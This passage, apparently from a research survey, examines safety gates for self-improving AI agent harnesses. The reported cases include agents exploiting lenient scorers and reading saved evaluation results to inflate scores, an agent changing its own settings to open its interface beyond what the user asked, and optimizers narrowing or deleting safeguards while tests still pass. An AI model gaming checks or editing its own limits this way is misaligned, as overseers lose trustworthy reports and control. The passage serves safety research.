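| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

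These percentages don't measure how often two edits clash in general. All the AgentDojo cases came from 60 versions of one refund calculation request and at most ten different pairs of edits. The researchers set out to show that such failures occur and don't claim to have measured how common they are in deployed agents.

Checking every pair of edits wouldn't be enough either. The same study tested sets of three edits and found 18 where the agent was safe with none, any one, or any two of the edits but failed with all three. Of these, 15 were among 138 eligible sets on AgentDojo and 3 were among 578 on Agent Security Bench.

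A gate that tests the whole agent can catch these failures, because the candidate contains every earlier edit. A gate will miss them if it tests edits separately and then merges them, or if no test case triggers the relevant edits together. For example, the suite might have no test that involves both Bob and the company account. When Zhang and colleagues applied SHE's method of retesting the whole harness, 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures remained.

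Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten items each in memory, prompts and tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine one item from each of two or three components. One more item in memory adds 120. With 100 items in each component, one more item adds 10,200.

The researchers therefore moved some of the safety checking from the gate to the agent's normal operation. Their monitor keeps a map of items that might interact. When an action would bring together all the items in an interaction, the monitor runs a safety check before the action takes effect. With the monitor, 2 of the 22 failures on AgentDojo and 1 of the 19 on Agent Security Bench remained. It checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. But the safety check used each benchmark's definition of a violation, and an operator will rarely have such a precise definition of every harm in advance.

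### A gate with several critics

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, built a gate that tests skills both alone and together. The gate, Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, puts each new skill before three critics:

- A program checks that the skill has the required format.
- A replay runs the agent on 14 reserved tasks with and without the skill, and rejects the skill if the success rate falls.
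- A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.

The gate then selects from the surviving skills. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the skill that most improves the agent's results in combination with those already chosen, until no remaining skill would improve them.

Over five rounds on 50 command-line tasks, the score of an agent that kept every skill rose from 48% to 62% and then fell to 50%, and the agent ended with 179 skills. With the gate, the agent improved every round, from 52% to 72%, and ended with 37 skills. These scores come from the same tasks that supplied the skills. On 25 separate tasks, the agent solved 44% with the selected skills and 32% with three basic ones, a difference of three tasks.

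Removing one part of the gate at a time shows which checks mattered.

| Version of the gate | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Full gate | 72% |
| Without the format check | 70% |
| Without the language model's review | 68% |
| Without joint selection | 64% |
| Without the replay | 62% |

The checks that involved running the agent helped most. The result without joint selection suggests that skills can interfere with each other even after each has passed on its own. Removing bad skills later helped much less. When the researchers deleted eight harmful skills from the agent that had kept everything, it recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points it had lost since its peak, because the same mistakes had been copied into later skills.

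All these figures measure task success. The language model's review covers unsafe advice, but the experiment didn't measure whether the agent became safer. Duan and colleagues tried a version of the same idea on their gridworld edits, with four critics judging each candidate alone. The AUC was 0.796, versus 0.970 when the same language model compared the candidate with an alternative, even though the critics read about twice as much text. Additional critics help if they examine different evidence, as the format check and the replay do, because critics that read the same record all miss whatever it leaves out.

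### Errors that the grader repeats

Even a test of the right behaviour can miss a loss if the grader's errors don't cancel between the two versions. Let $\Delta$ be the true rise in harmful answers and $\beta$ the grader error that remains in the comparison. The measured rise is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \Delta + \beta + \text{noise}.$$

More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct for harmful answers that the grader misses. Suppose 5% of the incumbent's answers are harmful and the grader catches all of them. The candidate gives harmful answers 10% of the time, but in a new format that makes the grader miss half of them. Both versions then appear to fail 5% of the time. After 10,000 runs per version, a gate that requires proof of safety would typically calculate an upper bound of about half a percentage point on the safety loss, when the true loss is five percentage points.

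Testing on new cases catches a candidate that won by luck on the old ones, but not one that won because the grader scores its style highly, since that style also raises its scores on the new cases.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports 11 kinds of evaluation failure from months of running automatic prompt improvement on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. Some came from the grader's judgement. One grader gave a software library four out of five and praised its error handling as defensive, although the library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error.

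Other failures came from the software or data around the grader. In one loop, the agent being improved was a code grader. An edit deleted its scoring instructions, and its output became unreadable. The test software then filled in a default score of three, which happened to be closer to the human scores than the original grader's ratings. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop accepted the broken version. In another loop, a data error labeled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses, and the optimizer removed the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt to match that label.

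Improvement loops also exploit grader errors that nobody has noticed. In one case, edits that changed only how an agent worded its explanations raised its reasoning score from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects.

Wahi tried to improve the code grader by rewriting its instructions. The grader initially matched the reference scores exactly on 25 of 54 code directories, and after four rounds of clearer definitions and stricter rules it still matched on only 23 to 25. When Wahi asked it to write its reasons before its score, it matched on 28. Wahi concludes that limiting what a grader can do works better than telling it what to value. That may be right, but the evidence is weak because the gain was only three directories in a single run, and another language model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

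### What fixed rules can check

Wahi's solution is to reject any edit that breaks a fixed rule, even if a language model approves it. To apply the rules, a program counts the changes in each edit, looks for added instructions to read files or run commands, and checks that the agent's output still has the right format. After accepting an edit, the loop reruns the training cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

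In about 50 rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 edits. Six of them had passed the fixed rules and the language model's review, but the agent performed worse when run with them. One lowered the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Fixed rules work for facts that a program can observe exactly, but most safety behaviours also involve a judgement.

| Behaviour | A fixed rule can check | Somebody has to judge |
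|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Whether the list of permissions changed | Whether the agent used a permission sensibly |
| File deletion | Whether the agent asked before deleting | Whether its question was clear |
| Privacy | Whether a planted account number left the system | Whether a description reveals who somebody is |
| Harmful requests | Whether the agent called a forbidden tool | Whether its answer would help someone cause harm |

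Rules also catch only the problems their designers thought of, and Wahi lists three of the 11 failures as having no mechanical remedy. One of the three is a grader that misjudges how serious problems are. It failed an agent because the agent flagged a 36-month contract term, which broke the client's rules, and not a stray semicolon.

For a veto gate, it makes sense to use fixed rules wherever the harm leaves an exact trace, and to regularly compare the grader's judgments with people's on the remaining cases. That comparison should include answers from recent candidates.

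### Keeping the tests informative

A safety test is useful only if the agent can't change it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading programs and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox where the agent runs. Letting the agent read these files can be as harmful as letting it change them. Some of Wahi's agents had access to saved results from earlier evaluations and scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. Without that access, the score was 68.1%.

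The problem came to light when agents passed a faulty test case whose reference answer was so odd that no honest analysis could produce it. Wahi now deliberately includes an impossible case in test sets, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation before the loop accepts any change.

There is also a theoretical reason to separate the gate from whatever proposes the edits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if candidates can depend on the gate's decision, no gate that always reaches a decision can be right about all of them, because a candidate could be an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. The proof doesn't show how often such candidates would arise in practice.

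Preventing an agent from changing a test doesn't fix flaws in the test. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts, tools and memory but not the part of the system that holds the scorers, the hidden data and the gate. A person must review any self-edit that raises the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from zero to one, which is sensible because a sudden large gain may mean that the scorer is faulty. The agents still exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within one round. In another run, an agent wrote a scorer that rewarded changes in the wrong direction, and none of the checks caught it.

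Some test cases should stay hidden from the agent and from the proposer, meaning whatever writes the agent's edits. The gate can limit its report to whether a candidate passed, and the proposer can learn from failures on a separate set. In Wahi's system, the proposer has no access to the reserved cases, and the program that runs the loop reads only their overall pass rate. Hidden cases still become less reliable as tests when they are reused.

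An operator therefore needs new test cases, for example from incidents, near misses and new tools the agent has acquired. Old cases are still worth keeping to catch known faults that return, unless a rule change has made their expected answers wrong.

Operators can also test the suite itself by removing a check on purpose to see whether any test fails. Software engineers call this mutation testing, which So and colleagues cite as a way to find gaps. If an agent no longer asks before deleting files and still passes every test, the suite probably needs another test, although a second safeguard may have hidden the loss.

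### Falsifiable release gates

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) combines several of these principles in one design. The developer writes the tests for a new capability before writing the capability, and every later version must also pass all the earlier tests. The agent may propose changes to its own policy, but only in a format that can't express a change to the tests or the gate. Stricter rules can take effect automatically once they pass, while looser ones need a person's approval. For edits that improve the agent's abilities, the gate requires a verified gain and does not rely only on old test cases.

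The design also includes a program that checks every state of a simplified model of the agent to confirm that no action can happen without permission. Soni then tests the program on deliberately broken models, such as one in which an action bypasses the permission step, and requires it to find the fault in each. A veto gate could be tested the same way, using a few agents that are known to be unsafe. If the gate accepted any of them, its earlier approvals would be weak evidence of safety.

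The main permission rule held in all 291 states of the simplified model, and the rules for accepting self-edits held for all 72 possible inputs to the gate. These results show that the gate applies its rules correctly to the information it gets, but not that the information is true. If a grader wrongly reports a verified gain, the gate will follow its rules and accept a bad edit.

Soni also ran the self-improvement gate on a real model, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that was merely more confident and another that was less accurate. This was a single run with faults that the design anticipated, and its designer wrote all the tests. The test suite grew from 122 tests to 563 as the system gained new abilities, and the original safety rules still held at each release. This result supports rerunning old tests after every change, but it can't show that the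 tests cover the new abilities well enough.

### Whether the agent will still accept correction

An agent could pass every test of its current behaviour and still have become harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns from both task results and human corrections. If its self-edits gradually reduce the weight it gives to corrections, it may keep doing its tasks well. The loss shows only when somebody corrects the agent and its behaviour barely changes.

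Researchers have proposed measuring how much an agent changes after a fixed set of corrections. A gate could give the same corrections to copies of the incumbent and the candidate, then compare the two on related cases that the corrections didn't mention. If the candidate improved less than the incumbent, it would fail. The researchers support the idea with a small synthetic study and haven't yet tested it on deployed agents.

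## Safeguards lost while every safety test still passes

Suppose an agent has two rules that stop it from deleting the wrong file. One requires it to ask the file's owner first, and the other limits it to the folder named in the request. Either rule alone prevents the harm, so a self-edit that drops one does not change the agent's score on the deletion test.

The score is correct because the edited agent is as safe as before, so neither more test cases nor a better grader would block the edit. But the agent now depends on a single rule. If a later edit rewords that rule, or a new model doesn't follow it reliably, the agent will start deleting the wrong files. An ordinary safety test measures only whether the agent is safe now, not whether it would stay safe after such a change.

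### Counting the safeguards that can still fail

The depth of an agent is the smallest number of further safeguards whose removal would make it unsafe. Let $T$ be the set of safeguards it has, $h(T)$ the rate at which it causes harm with them, and $\tau$ the highest acceptable rate. The agent is protected if $h(T) \le \tau$ and unprotected otherwise. Its depth is

$$m(T) = \min\{\,|T \setminus T'| : T' \subseteq T,\ h(T') > \tau\,\},$$

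where $|T \setminus T'|$ is the number of safeguards removed. An agent that is already unprotected has depth 0.

As an example, give the file-deleting agent a third safeguard, a general warning to be careful, and set the limit at 5%.

| Safeguards kept | Harm rate | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, folder limit, warning | 0% | 2 |
| Ask, folder limit | 0% | 2 |
| Ask, warning | 0% | 1 |
| Folder limit, warning | 0% | 1 |
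| Ask | 1% | 1 |
| Folder limit | 1% | 1 |
| Warning | 20% | 0 |
| None | 60% | 0 |

With all three safeguards the depth is only 2, because the warning can't keep the harm rate below 5% on its own. Dropping the warning therefore leaves the depth at 2, while dropping the folder limit reduces it to 1. Neither change by itself affects the harm rate. If an agent loses both the folder limit and the warning, its measured harm rate rises from 0% to 1%, and it fails the safety test only when it also stops asking.

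The removal of a safeguard is masked if the agent is protected both before and after it. A series of masked removals can take an agent from depth 2 to depth 1 while it still passes every safety test.

### Two environments and 411 loops

So and colleagues call this process masked erosion and measured it in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, an agent works in apps such as Gmail and Amazon for a user and keeps notes of login details. In the trap tasks, the note for the app it needs contains another person's working login. A program records harm if the agent does anything with that login beyond logging in, or if the other person's account changes. The harness has four safeguards:

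- an owner label on every note;
- a matching rule, which allows a login from the notes only if it matches the user's own;
- an account check after logging in;
- a caution rule against acting for anyone else.

In OpsSim, the agent clears old cache and lock entries. In the trap tasks, a shortcut suggested in its notes would also delete an entry still in use. The safeguards are instructions to stay within the scope of the request, ask the owner before deleting, use administrator rights only when necessary, and do a dry run before deleting many entries at once.

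The researchers measured harm for all 16 combinations of the four safeguards in each environment. In AppWorld, an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash misused a login in 69% of trap tasks when it had no safeguards and in none when it had all four. The owner label and the matching rule each kept misuse below 5% on their own, but the other two safeguards did not, so the full harness had depth 2.

The study then ran 411 self-improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, the edits were planted, and each round proposed removing one of the remaining safeguards at random. In the other 18, a language model wrote its own edits. Most loops lasted eight rounds and compared the two versions on 40 tasks per round, including about four trap tasks. Planting the edits makes the gates easy to compare but can't show how often a real optimizer would propose such removals. Because each environment has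 only one type of harm, the study also can't show how common overlapping safeguards are.

### Why four trap tasks are not enough

Suppose a gate rejects a candidate if it causes harm on any trap task that the incumbent handled safely. After a masked removal, the candidate causes harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. The chance that four independent trap tasks reveal any new harm is therefore at most

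$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19.$$

Masked removals in AppWorld caused new harm in about 1.6% of trap tasks, so running four tasks would reveal the harm only about 6% of the time. If the new harm appears in only 0.8% of tasks, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 200 paired runs. Some masked removals cause no new harm at all, so no number of runs would detect them.

The table compares five gates in AppWorld, with six loops each. The batch veto is the greedy rule plus the check on about four trap tasks. The large-audit veto instead runs each new candidate 120 times on trap tasks and rejects it for any new harm or for a harm rate above 5%. The paired gate applies McNemar's test to task success and ignores harm. The ablation gate removes each safeguard in turn and tests the candidate without it.

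| Gate | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final depth | Ordinary tasks solved | Misuse with a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 36% | 48% |
| Batch veto | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 41% | 40% |
| Large-audit veto | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 44% | 21% |
| Ablation | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 37% | 4% |
| Paired | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 39% | 0.4% |

Four of the greedy loops removed every safeguard. The large-audit veto kept all six agents protected, but five of them ended with a depth of only 1. The batch veto was much better at catching removals that made the agent unsafe, where new harm appeared in 14 of 18 cases, than masked removals, where it appeared in 2 of 29.

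Giving harm a larger weight in the score doesn't help either. When So and colleagues recalculated the AppWorld decisions, a greedy gate accepted 57% of masked removals with no penalty for harm and still accepted 56% with an infinite one, because a penalty has no effect when the tests detect no harm.

A large audit works well when safeguards don't overlap. In a version of OpsSim where each type of trap had exactly one safeguard against it, the large-audit veto rejected all 23 removals that the greedy rule would have accepted. All six agents kept every safeguard and still solved every ordinary task.

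### The same harness with a weaker model

The last column of the table comes from running the finished harnesses with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. In the first three rounds of one loop under the batch veto, the gate accepted the removal of the account check, the owner label and the caution rule. It then rejected all five proposals to remove the matching rule. The finished agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B.

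The owner label made most of the difference for Qwen3-30B, as the results for the 11 different final harnesses show.

| Safeguards in the final harness | Runs with misuse under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|
| Owner label and at least one other | 2 of 200 |
| Owner label alone | 9 of 40 |
| No owner label | 89 of 200 |

DeepSeek follows the matching rule about as reliably as the owner label, so either safeguard is enough on its own. Qwen3-30B mostly fails to follow the matching rule when it is the only safeguard. Changing the model can therefore disable several safeguards at once, so depth measured with one model only roughly predicts safety with another. Across the 11 harnesses, depth had a rank correlation of 0.65 with safety under Qwen3-30B. The average harm after removing one random safeguard predicted misuse better, with a correlation of 0.80.

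These effects are probably unusually large. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so nobody would choose it for this job. Among harnesses that were still protected with DeepSeek, switching to Qwen3-30B led to misuse in 0.4% of runs for those from the paired gate and 30% for those from the greedy, split-half and veto gates. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap was 2.5 points. The experiment also assumes that the operator doesn't retest the harness after changing the model.

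Other harnesses gave mixed results when moved to different models. Qu and colleagues developed theirs with DeepSeek-V3.2, and it also made agents safer with three other models, compared with no defence. Mao and colleagues developed SafeEvolve's harness on a model with 4 billion parameters. It improved safety on a model with 8 billion but did little for one with 1.7 billion, perhaps because the smallest model couldn't follow the guidance. When Khan and colleagues moved their harness from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.3-Codex, 16% of attacks through injected instructions succeeded, compared with 24% with no harness, but the success rate of requests for harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 10.7%.

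The gains in task success may disappear when the operator changes models. *VERSE* (2026) reports that ten harnesses developed for one model gave almost no benefit on average when another model used them. An operator who changes models could therefore lose the improvement that justified removing a safeguard, while the safeguard is still missing.

A model's own habits can also hide the loss of a safeguard. In a simulated shop, So and colleagues deleted the rule requiring the agent to ask for confirmation before changing an order or account. DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. No test with that model would reveal the missing rule, but a model without the habit might need it.

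### Removals accepted by chance and for real gains

If a gate can't detect the lost depth, its decision depends on what the removal does to task success. Let $g$ be the true gain in the share of tasks solved, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a single task, and $n$ the number of tasks. The gain measured in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}.$$

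The chances that a greedy gate and a paired gate at the 5% level accept the removal are then approximately

$$P_{\text{greedy}} \approx \Phi(z), \qquad P_{\text{paired}} \approx \Phi(z - 1.645),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below $x$. If the removal has no effect on task success, $z$ is 0. The greedy gate then accepts it almost half the time, slightly less because it rejects ties, and the paired gate accepts it 5% of the time. If the removal brings a real gain with $z = 3$, the greedy gate accepts it 99.9% of the time and the paired gate 91%.

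In AppWorld, the safeguards hardly affected task success, so whether a gate accepted their removal was mostly luck. The greedy gate accepted 15 of 24 masked removals and the paired gate accepted 2 of 42. Even with the paired gate, a projection from the measured acceptance rates gives a 19% chance that the agent is unprotected after 64 rounds and a 77% chance after 200. The paired gate also misses most small improvements. It would accept a real improvement of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, while the greedy gate would accept it 96% of the time. The paired gate would accept an improvement of 27.5 points 91% of the time.

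In OpsSim, the researchers could make the safeguards lower task performance by limiting the agent to three steps per task, since a safeguard such as asking the owner uses up a step. Under this limit, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. The paired gate let 7 of 12 agents become unprotected.

The same pattern held across both environments and all the models tested. The paired gate accepted 46 of the 92 proposals in which a removal brought a gain large enough for the test to detect reliably, but only 9 of the other 292.

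An error budget for the whole run helps only with safeguard removals that pass by luck. In a simulation of 200 rounds, spreading a fixed budget across the decisions reduced the risk of an unprotected agent in AppWorld from 79% to almost zero. In the three-step version of OpsSim, the risk was still 60%, because removing the safeguard really did improve task success, so accepting the change was not a statistical error.

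### How a larger batch can remove more safeguards

A larger batch of tasks normally makes a gate more reliable. But if the gate tests only task success, a larger batch also makes it more likely to detect the small gain from removing a safeguard and accept the edit.

To test this, So and colleagues gave the agent enough steps that its safeguards didn't hurt its performance, then had the owner not answer on some tasks. This let them control how much the confirmation rule hurt performance. The table shows how many of six agents became unprotected under the paired gate.

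| Task success lost to the confirmation rule | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks per batch | 120 tasks per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | not run | 0 | 5 |
| 8 points | not run | 1 | 5 |
| 15 points | 0 | 6 | not run |

When the safety rule lowered task success by 15 percentage points, all six harnesses kept it with 20-task batches, but all six lost it with 40-task batches. The difference comes from McNemar's test, which the gate uses to judge whether an edit's gain is significant. In a batch of 20, removing the rule wins about three extra tasks and loses none. That happens by chance one time in eight, so the gain isn't significant and the rule stays. In a batch of 40, removing it wins about six, which happens by chance one time in 64, so the gate accepts the removal.

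The 120-task results are less certain. The environment had only 60 tasks of each type, so the gate drew some tasks more than once and counted the repeats as new evidence. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances.

The batch veto worked better with more trap tasks in the version of OpsSim without overlapping safeguards. As the share of trap tasks rose from 10% to 30% and then 50%, the number of agents that became unprotected fell from five of six to two and then one. With overlapping safeguards, the agents stayed protected when half the tasks were traps, but the gate accepted all 17 masked removals.

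The researchers had predicted the effect of batch size before running these loops. Their simulation showed protection breaking down at a penalty of 20, 9 and 3 points for the three batch sizes. They were less successful elsewhere. Of the 177 predictions registered during the study, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. For example, they had expected the AppWorld removals to pass because of real gains, and attributed the passes to luck only after the gains failed to replicate.

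### Edits that a language model wrote

In the 18 loops without planted edits, DeepSeek proposed the changes and was instructed to make the harness cheaper to run. It rarely deleted a safeguard and more often narrowed one. One edit told the agent that, after logging in, it should check the account only when it was unsure whose login it had used. With that as its only safeguard, the agent misused logins in 63% of trap runs, compared with 38% with the original check.

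The loops accepted ten edits to safety text, and seven of them relaxed a check. On new tasks, the ten edits improved success by 7.5 points on average, although the true gain could be as small as 1 point.

The researchers also ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, three times without modifying it. GEPA scored candidates on task success alone. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, and none led to misuse with DeepSeek. But in two of them, GEPA had rewritten the template for notes so that each note told the agent to log in with the stored details. With Qwen3-30B, one of these two harnesses led to misused logins in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40, compared with none in 80 runs of the original harness. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an added instruction can weaken protection even when every safeguard is still there, so checking a list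 of safeguards would miss the problem.

### Freezing safety text

The simplest remedy is to stop the loop from editing safeguards. In four of the loops where DeepSeek wrote the edits, the program restored the original safety text before testing each candidate. All four final harnesses kept that text and solved 73% of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 60% for three loops under an ordinary greedy gate. The four harnesses led to misuse in none of the runs with DeepSeek and in 1.9% of those with Qwen3-30B. Freezing the safety text didn't seem to reduce performance on ordinary tasks, but with so few loops, this isn't good evidence that it improves performance.

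Even if some text is frozen, edits elsewhere can still change the agent's behaviour. One loop added a tip elsewhere in the harness that discouraged extra account checks. Somebody also has to know which text matters for safety, and they might not have thought to freeze the note templates that GEPA rewrote.

Telling an agent not to edit its safeguards is a poor way to freeze them. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) studied an agent that could change its own settings, including where it may write files and who may contact it. When a user asked to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, the agent opened its interface to the local network in five of six attempts, although the user never mentioned that setting.

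A prompt that named the six forbidden settings stopped every request that used those names, but not requests that described only a goal. The agent saved a forbidden change on 10 of 36 such requests, compared with 8 of 36 without the prompt. A prompt that described the forbidden effects stopped requests that described only a goal, but not requests that named the settings. A check in the program that saves the settings blocked every forbidden change. Agents attempted forbidden changes in 65 of 167 test cases and saved none. Recording the attempts matters because agents that never tried would also have saved no forbidden changes.

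That check covers only one tool, so an agent that can run shell commands could edit the settings file directly. *Exo* (2026) describes dividing the whole harness into a protected layer and an editable one. The protected layer stores credentials and the record of past actions, and controls the sandbox and when edited code takes effect. The agent can rewrite everything else, including its tools and its procedure for improving itself. The equivalent protection for a written rule such as "ask the owner first" would be a program that blocks all deletions until the owner has answered.

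### Testing the agent with each safeguard removed

Power companies usually design a grid so that it can still supply everyone after any one line or generator fails. Similarly, the ablation gate accepts a self-edit to the safety text only if the candidate would remain protected after losing any one of its safeguards. A protected agent that meets this condition has a depth of at least 2.

So and colleagues gave each reduced version 30 trap tasks. In AppWorld, the ablation gate kept all six agents protected and didn't reduce task success compared with the greedy gate. It used about as many safety runs as the large-audit veto but kept more safeguards in all six pairs of matched loops. Four of the six agents still ended at depth 1, because 30 runs are too few to measure the harm rate precisely. With 30 runs, a reduced version with a true harm rate of 10% passes 18% of the time.

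The price was higher in OpsSim with three steps per task, where safeguards were costly.

| Gate | Loops that became unprotected | Ordinary tasks solved | Harm in trap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 100% | 29% |
| Paired | 4 of 6 | 100% | 13% |
| Greedy, with the confirmation rule frozen | 0 of 6 | 95% | 0% |
| Ablation | 0 of 6 | 65% | 0% |

The ablation gate kept three safeguards but lowered task success by 35 points, although its agents still did far better than the founder, which solved 27% of tasks. Freezing the confirmation rule lowered task success by only 5 points. But the researchers had to know that this was the one rule sufficient by itself for DeepSeek, and the loops still deleted other safeguards that reduced task success, so few may be left if the rule fails.

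Ablation tests also need more runs as harnesses grow. At 30 runs each, four safeguards take 120 runs per candidate and 20 safeguards take 600. Removing one safeguard at a time doesn't show what happens if two fail together, just as testing single edits misses the harmful combinations that Zhang and colleagues found. Testing every pair of 20 safeguards would take another 5,700 runs. Ablation tests can also miss weaker wording. The matching rule became weaker in all three loops where DeepSeek wrote the edits and the ablation gate judged them.

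The test cases also have to put the agent in situations where the missing safeguard would have mattered. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 small changes to ten systems of cooperating agents and checked whether typical test suites detected them. The suites most often missed the deletion of a restriction on which tools an agent may use. Three ordinary suites detected only 19% to 28% of the detectable deletions, because deleting a restriction breaks nothing and an agent seldom tries a forbidden tool unprompted. A suite with a test for every restriction detected all the detectable deletions, but the researchers had used that suite to decide which deletions were detectable.

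An operator who might switch to a cheaper model can also run the ablation tests with that model. When So and colleagues ran them with Qwen3-30B instead of DeepSeek, the gate accepted no removals, and the final agents did not misuse any logins with either model.

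## What keeps running after a rejection or a change in the rules

When a gate rejects a candidate, the agent's current version keeps running, which protects users only if that version is safe. Suppose the current version deletes the wrong file in 10% of risky cases and the candidate does so in 15%. The gate should reject the candidate, but the agent will still delete the wrong file in 10% of risky cases.

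The incumbent may be unsafe because the gate accepted it by mistake, because a new test has revealed an old fault, or because the rules have changed since its last test. Neither rejecting an edit nor abstaining fixes this, since both leave the incumbent in place.

AI companies face the same problem with whole models. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision did not affect the models people were already using. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a company safety framework that withholds a model from deployment if its risk is unacceptable but has no provision for a model already running.

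### Three decisions in each round

A self-improvement loop has to decide:

- which versions pass the current tests;
- which version runs until the next round;
- which version the proposer edits next.

Simple loops let one version win all three. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied the decisions separately. In their loop, a language model proposes two candidates, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the gate tests both along with the incumbent $b$. The versions that pass form the set

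$$A = \{a \in \{b, c_1, c_2\} : a \text{ passes the current tests}\}.$$

The loop runs the highest-ranked version in the set, for example the cheapest, and needs a fallback rule for when the set is empty.

| Fallback rule | What runs next | What its safety depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | The version that has just failed | Unsafe if it failed a safety test |
| Restore the founder | The original version | Whether the founder is safe under current conditions |
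| Validated rollback | An earlier version that passes the current tests, or nothing if none does | Whether the tests cover the relevant harms |
| Pause | Nothing, until some version passes | Whether stopping does harm |

A gate can detect an empty set only if the incumbent must also meet a floor.

### A stored permission that goes out of date

The experiments used small programs that decide whether to carry out protected actions: reading data, writing files inside a permitted folder, using tools that need approval, and taking actions that need a user's consent. Requests arrive mixed with other events, such as a permission being withdrawn. Language models rewrote the programs, usually to make them run more efficiently, and were told that the programs must still follow all the rules.

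The test environment recorded every action independently of what the program reported. A program counted as fully correct only if it took no unauthorised action and completed all the permitted work.

In one task, a full permission check uses 12 units and looking up a permission's version number uses one. The founder program does a full check before every action. A rewritten program stores the result and checks again only when the version number changes. It passed all the original tests and used fewer units.

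The researchers then introduced delegated permissions. Suppose a folder's owner lets Ana read it, and Ana passes her permission on to an agent. If the owner later revokes Ana's permission, the agent's permission ends too, but its version number stays the same. The rewritten program therefore keeps reading the folder. The founder stops, because it checks the current permission every time.

The researchers ran 72 runs, 24 for each of three language models, and after four rounds of each run they introduced one of two rules that no earlier test had included. One involved delegation, and the other made permission depend on a resource's classification. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 were unsafe under the new rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss permitted work instead. Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct, as did all 72 founders.

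### Old scores that keep an unsafe program in use

The unsafe programs were easy to repair. When the loop kept editing the current program and testing it against the new rules, it soon produced safe replacements. The failures lasted when the loop chose programs from an archive using scores from before the rules changed.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same problem in existing software, using OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They ran 48 histories and introduced a new rule after the eighth edit in each. In 22 of them, stored scores kept an unsafe program in use, and it was still in use after 100 edits even though the archive contained a correct program.

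In one history, a program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero under the new tests. The loop kept choosing it even though the archive held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits. When the researchers refreshed the stored scores in a copy of the same history, the loop switched to the program from the thirteenth edit before writing any new code.

The table compares the two methods after 60 edits. The independent tests combined events in ways that the original suite did not.

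| Scores used | Unsafe on original tests | Fully correct on original tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. When it checked request A, it updated the number, which made an outdated answer to request B look current. Refreshing the scores could not reveal this bug because no test in the original suite exposed it.

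The researchers also tried Casbin, a real library for enforcing permissions. Using stored scores left 12 of 24 histories unsafe, while using current tests left none. This time the failures appeared with Sonnet, so they don't depend only on which model does the editing.

### Re-testing the version that runs

An archive loop can use stored scores to choose which version to run and which version to edit. In the 72 runs of the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues re-tested versions for one of these choices, for both, or for neither. The last two columns count versions, out of 432, over the six rounds after the rule change.

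| Re-tests the version to edit | Re-tests the version to run | Runs that end unsafe, of 72 | Unsafe versions edited | Unsafe versions run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22 | 47 | 132 |
| Yes | No | 22 | 0 | 132 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Re-testing only the version to edit gives the proposer a sound starting point, but it doesn't ensure that the loop runs the repaired version. In 123 of the 132 cases where an unsafe version ran, the loop had a new candidate that passed the current tests but kept running the old program because its stored score was better. Re-testing only the version to run fixed this and increased the number of test runs by 23%, though the loop still sometimes edited unsafe versions.

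### When every candidate fails

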